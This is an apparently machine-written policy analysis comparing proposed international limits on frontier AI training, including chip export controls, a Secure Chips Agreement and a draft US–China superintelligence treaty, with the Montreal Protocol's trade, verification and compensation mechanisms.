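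The controls exempt technology that is already public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but the controls would not cover their open-weight versions. They would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. A Chinese developer can therefore avoid needing a licence by publishing its model's weights. A treaty limiting frontier AI would need to restrict such releases instead of exempting them, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

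### The controls compared with Article 4

| Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol | Closest American rule | Closest rule in China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider is a state that has not accepted the limits (paragraph 9) | Mainly companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and buyers in places where smuggling is likely | No country named |
| Members may not buy the chemicals from outsiders (1) | None | None |
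| Members may not sell the chemicals to outsiders (2) | Licence needed for advanced chips | Ban or licence for 23 AI technologies |
| Members may not buy listed products containing the chemicals (3) | None | None |
| Members considered banning goods made with the chemicals (4) | Licence needed for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | None, since foreigners may use the models online |
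| Members discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals (5) | Licence needed for chipmaking machines | Licence needed for some chip-design and model technology |
| Outsiders that meet the limits may trade (8) | None | None, but public technology is exempt for everyone |

The most important difference is paragraph 8, which let Colombia keep its trade in 1993 by showing that it met the ozone limits, although it had not joined. A Chinese company cannot get American chips by training only small, well-tested models, because the rule depends on where the company is headquartered. The list of countries follows arms embargoes, so China could not leave it by changing its AI policy. China has obtained relief through trade talks or by Nvidia giving the US government a share of its sales, which gave the Chinese government a reason to bargain but no reason to limit AI.

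The countries that imposed the Montreal Protocol's Article 4 trade bans had accepted the treaty's limits themselves. American companies face no comparable limit on training, so Chinese officials can reasonably see the chip controls as an attempt to win the AI race rather than slow it. The Article 4 bans worked best when every country had joined the treaty, but controls meant to keep a rival behind depend on excluding it.

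Like a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, rented computing is made with a restricted product but does not contain it. The American rule on data centres therefore attempts a kind of control that the ozone parties abandoned. It should be easier to enforce than a ban on such circuit boards, because a data centre operator has a continuing contract with each customer and can ask who owns that customer, although a customer could hide behind a front company.

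### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed turning the chip controls into a treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). NPT members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An International AI Agency would set similar safeguards for frontier training and check that states followed them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy them again.

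This would add the condition that today's controls lack. Belfield also thinks chips suit such a treaty better than nuclear material does. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6–59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. The chips covered would be fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the treaty would not affect phones and laptops. Buyers couldn't rely on a stockpile for long, because chips several years old are no longer competitive, whereas stored CFCs stay usable for years.

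The producing countries would have their own reason to take part. If they regulated frontier AI at home, companies could move to a "compute haven", a country that attracts data centres by having no rules, and undercut those that stayed. Refusing to supply chips to such a country would protect the producing countries' industries as well as their safety. Barrett argued that the ozone bans were credible for the same reason, since they protected members' own manufacturers.

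Belfield proposes four steps:

1. Each chip gets a unique identity in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Every owner becomes responsible for passing the chip on legally, and auditors check at random.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. One such control measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which shows roughly how far away it is. Others limit how many chips can work together or stop a chip that does not receive regular permission to run.
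4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside.

Belfield accepts that countries may resent the agreement, as they have resented the NPT, for dividing the world into states that are allowed a technology and states that are not. Large buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would be most likely to object. China might see the agreement as another hostile measure. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls do not.

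That offer would mean little to China if it couldn't join the agency that judges compliance, and Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies. The agreement would then pressure third countries and leave the two leading powers competing. It also depends on Belfield's stated assumption that progress will keep coming mainly from ever larger amounts of compute. Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models have since weakened that assumption.

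### A draft treaty that begins with the United States and China

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would be the founding members, and each could veto decisions.

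The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. This would stop new models on today's scale but let people keep using existing ones. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspection.

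The proposed treaty's trade rules are closer to Article 4 than anything now in force. Its technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, even when the buyer is a member. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Montreal had a weaker version of this problem, since a member could have built CFC plants during its grace period.

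Under the draft's basic rules, a non-member could still rent chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors would be watching. A country would therefore join to own chips and use them freely for permitted work, such as running existing models. Members could also cut off rentals to non-members or stop them from using members' AI models.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most states don't recognise it, so it would be hard to include in an AI treaty, as it was in earlier ones. It already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants without belonging to the NPT, and the draft's commentary suggests a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan also kept to the ozone limits from outside the Montreal Protocol, but at that time it depended on members to buy its exports, while members of an AI treaty would depend on it for chips.

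The draft treaty also restricts some AI research, because better methods would undermine the limits on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about nine days, and the treaty would let anyone own sixteen without inspection. The research restrictions may slow this trend, but they would be harder to verify than a count of chips and would limit what scientists could publish. The ozone treaty never restricted research and depended on it.

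The draft would let members disable a dangerous project's computers if sanctions failed. It does not automatically exempt non-members that respect the limits, and such an exemption would be hard to administer without inspecting them. The researchers accept that their treaty would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

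### The ten-country example with a prize for outsiders

In the ten-country example, complying costs a country 4 and gives it a benefit of 1, and each member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider. With k other members, a country's net gain from joining rather than staying out is −3 + 0.5k, which is positive once seven others have joined.

An AI treaty would add another incentive to stay out, because a country outside the treaty has a better chance of leading in commerce and weapons if other countries hold back. Suppose each of the k members adds 0.8 to the value of staying out by holding back. A country gives up that value when it joins, so joining is worth −3 + 0.5k − 0.8k, or −3 − 0.3k. Joining is then always a net loss, and the loss grows with each new member.

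Staying outside the Montreal Protocol could have brought a similar gain, because an outside producer could have taken over members' CFC customers. The treaty's ban on buying from outsiders mostly removed that gain. Refusing to buy an outsider's AI services would remove less of the gain from staying out, because the outsider could still use its models in its own army and economy.

Denying chips to outsiders reduces the prize itself. If it removes 90% of the prize, an outsider keeps only 0.08 for each member, and joining is worth −3 + 0.42k, which becomes positive once eight others have joined.

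| Other members | No prize | Prize of 0.8 per member | Chip denial removes 90% of the prize | Chip denial removes 75% of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.0 | −4.2 | −1.32 | −1.8 |
| 6 | 0 | −4.8 | −0.48 | −1.2 |
| 7 | +0.5 | −5.1 | −0.06 | −0.9 |
| 8 | +1.0 | −5.4 | +0.36 | −0.6 |
| 9 | +1.5 | −5.7 | +0.78 | −0.3 |

Chip denial therefore has to remove at least about 79% of the prize, or even the last outsider does better by staying out. The calculation also assumes that the countries that make the chips are already members. A country with its own chip industry loses less from the ban. If denial removes only half of its prize, joining still leaves it 2.1 worse off than staying out when all nine others have joined.

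Scher and colleagues rely on fear of the technology to bring in the two leading powers. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so one outsider could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. If so, the last country to join would gain far more than 1 from complying. It would join even without chip denial if it valued that gain at more than 6.7, which is the cost of 4 plus the prize of 7.2, minus the 4.5 in penalties it avoids. A government that takes the danger seriously might value the gain much more highly, but one that doubts the danger would not.

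### Smuggling, Chinese chips and retaliation

Nobody knows how far today's chip controls reduce the gain from staying outside limits on frontier AI, but many chips still get through. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is more than forty times the power drawn by a 25,000-chip cluster that could reach 10²⁶ operations in four months.

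Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that can legally be sold to China. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, a price that Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers reach. Their firm sells data on this market and has long argued that the controls leak, but the prices are hard to explain if these are ordinary servers.

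Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, which these figures contradict. A better reply is that enforcement has been weak and can improve. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and say banks have paused loans for related projects. Under the 2025 draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China would also be a member, so smugglers would lose their largest customer. The smaller countries left outside would find it hard to hide a large cluster.

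China can also make its own chips. Belfield expected a fully Chinese supply chain to take years or even decades, but Scher and colleagues say that China already produces some notable AI chips. China's draft export list includes designs for AI processors and memory chips, which suggests that its government thinks these designs are worth protecting. The controls give Chinese companies more reason to make chips, because they can make sales in China that Nvidia cannot. A chip ban therefore probably weakens over time, whereas the ozone bans grew stronger as countries joined, so governments that want a treaty have a reason to negotiate it soon.

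China has also shown that it can retaliate. It restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minor metals that electronics and weapons makers need, then paused the restrictions as part of a trade truce. In late November 2026 it extended the pause but kept the option of responding if Washington added more chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If every outsider in the ten-country example imposed the same penalty of 0.5 on each member, only the last outsider would gain by joining, even with 90% chip denial.

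The hardest objection is that no ban can isolate a leading power. The ozone parties avoided this problem in 2003 by postponing a ban on trading HCFCs with developing countries, which would have cut off China. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, members would have to deny chips to the country that designs most of them. If China stayed out, American leaders would be asking their own companies to stop while a rival continued.

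Belfield's agreement accepts the second situation and relies on the allies' lead. The 2025 draft avoids both situations by requiring the United States and China to agree before the trade rules apply to anyone else. Trade restrictions would then put pressure on the remaining countries, as the ozone bans did on exporters such as South Korea, but they could not bring about the initial agreement between the United States and China.

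### Checking compliance without a trace in the air

The United States and China would each agree to limits on frontier AI only if it could tell whether the other was cheating. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China because the gas drifted to stations in South Korea and Japan, where they could measure it without China's permission. AI training uses electricity and gives off heat, but it releases nothing distinctive that crosses a border.

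An inspector therefore has to look for the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000, which would draw about 14 megawatts. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Agencies could also use sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Trade in chips leaves records, much as trade in ozone-depleting chemicals does, and the gap between Chinese and Taiwanese customs figures resembles the trade data that exposed South Korea's HCFC exports in 2010.

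Counting chips does not show how they are being used, because the same chips can run an existing model one day and train a new one the next. One remedy is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would let them run a large model but not train one, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work a data centre has declared and compare the results. Controls inside the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but the draft treaty's commentary expects them to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, it proposes putting inspectors and cameras in data centres, which governments may refuse for military sites. The draft allows less intrusive checks there, though other members may think them unfair.

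Detection would also have to be much faster. Scientists reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions about six years after it began, and governments were able to stop them while the damage to the ozone layer was still small. A secret training run could finish within months and produce a model that its owners could copy and hide. This is why the draft treaty bans training a powerful model, not just releasing it.

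### Who would need paying

Payments could do some of what trade pressure cannot. In the ten-country example without chip denial, a sixth country loses 4.5 by joining five members. The five together gain 5 from its restraint, so they could just afford to compensate it. If chip denial removes 90% of the prize, the sixth country needs only 0.9 in compensation. With only four members and no denial, a fifth country would lose 4.2 by joining and the four would gain 4, which is too little to compensate it.

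Most governments have no realistic chance of training a frontier model, so they would give up little by joining. Their main concern is probably access, as it was for countries that bought CFCs but did not make them. The IAEA both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear power, and Belfield wants the AI agency to do the same for AI. It could help poorer countries with training, computing infrastructure and AI projects for public purposes.

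Several proposals would fund this. Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, later set a target of $3 billion. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 chip, €500 million would buy fewer than 20,000 chips and $3 billion fewer than 100,000, with nothing left for buildings or electricity.

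These sums are large compared with the ozone treaty's Fund, which will have $695 million for 2027–2029. But the proposals are meant to help countries use AI, not to reward them for accepting a limit on it. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism discouraged countries from accepting limits. To avoid this, a fund tied to an AI treaty would have to pay only members.

Members could share access to their models more easily than money. Access costs little to provide, and members could withdraw it from a country that broke the rules, whereas they could not take back a downloaded copy. Access would be worth less as long as anyone can download a model only about four months behind the best. Renting out computing power is also better than donating chips, because a country could use donated chips for forbidden training. India similarly made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada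 had supplied for peaceful research. Under the draft treaty, a member could let poorer countries use its chips remotely while inspectors watched.

The countries that already lead in AI would be the most expensive to compensate. China is no longer the poor country that asked for money in 1990, and Congress is unlikely to vote to pay a rival to stop building AI. China might not want money anyway, since what it would give up is largely power.

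China does want chips from the United States. As a member of the draft treaty, it could normally buy them for monitored use. This access would be a side payment that costs the American government no money and brings Nvidia revenue. But it would also give China more computing power to use if it ever left the treaty, weakening the advantage the United States has tried to protect since 2022. The draft also allows limits on annual chip production, which would reduce that risk.

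The United States would give up the most, because it has the leading models and most of the world's AI computing power. No fund could compensate it, and its government would have to decide that the added safety was worth losing its lead. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also lose income if a limit reduced chip sales. Their companies could claim compensation, though they would probably still sell chips for permitted uses.

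### Whether a forgone model has a price

The Multilateral Fund could work out incremental costs from invoices, because the old and new coolants did the same job. Frontier AI has no permitted substitute that does everything the banned model would have done, so a payment would have to cover the profits, or the military advantage, of a model that nobody has built.

Governments would disagree widely about that figure and have good reason to exaggerate it. India's estimate of its CFC costs was far above the Fund's first offer, even though its factories' machines and products were known. A forecast of what a future model might earn has no such basis. Paying countries for those forgone earnings could also reward them for starting projects just to be paid to stop, as factories once profited from making HFC-23 so that they could destroy it.

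A developer's forgone profit would also depend on who else had stopped. It would be large under a treaty with few members and perhaps close to zero under one that included everyone, because no rival could take the developer's customers. Under the Montreal Protocol, the extra cost of a new coolant varied much less with the number of members.

Some costs of an AI treaty would be easy to estimate. A university with 64 H100s, worth about $2 million, would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. A fund could pay for the move, the hosting and any extra network charges. It could also pay for cameras, inspectors and new chip controls in countries that could not afford them. If the US government took over private chips, the Constitution would require it to pay their owners fair compensation, which could be based on the chips' market price.
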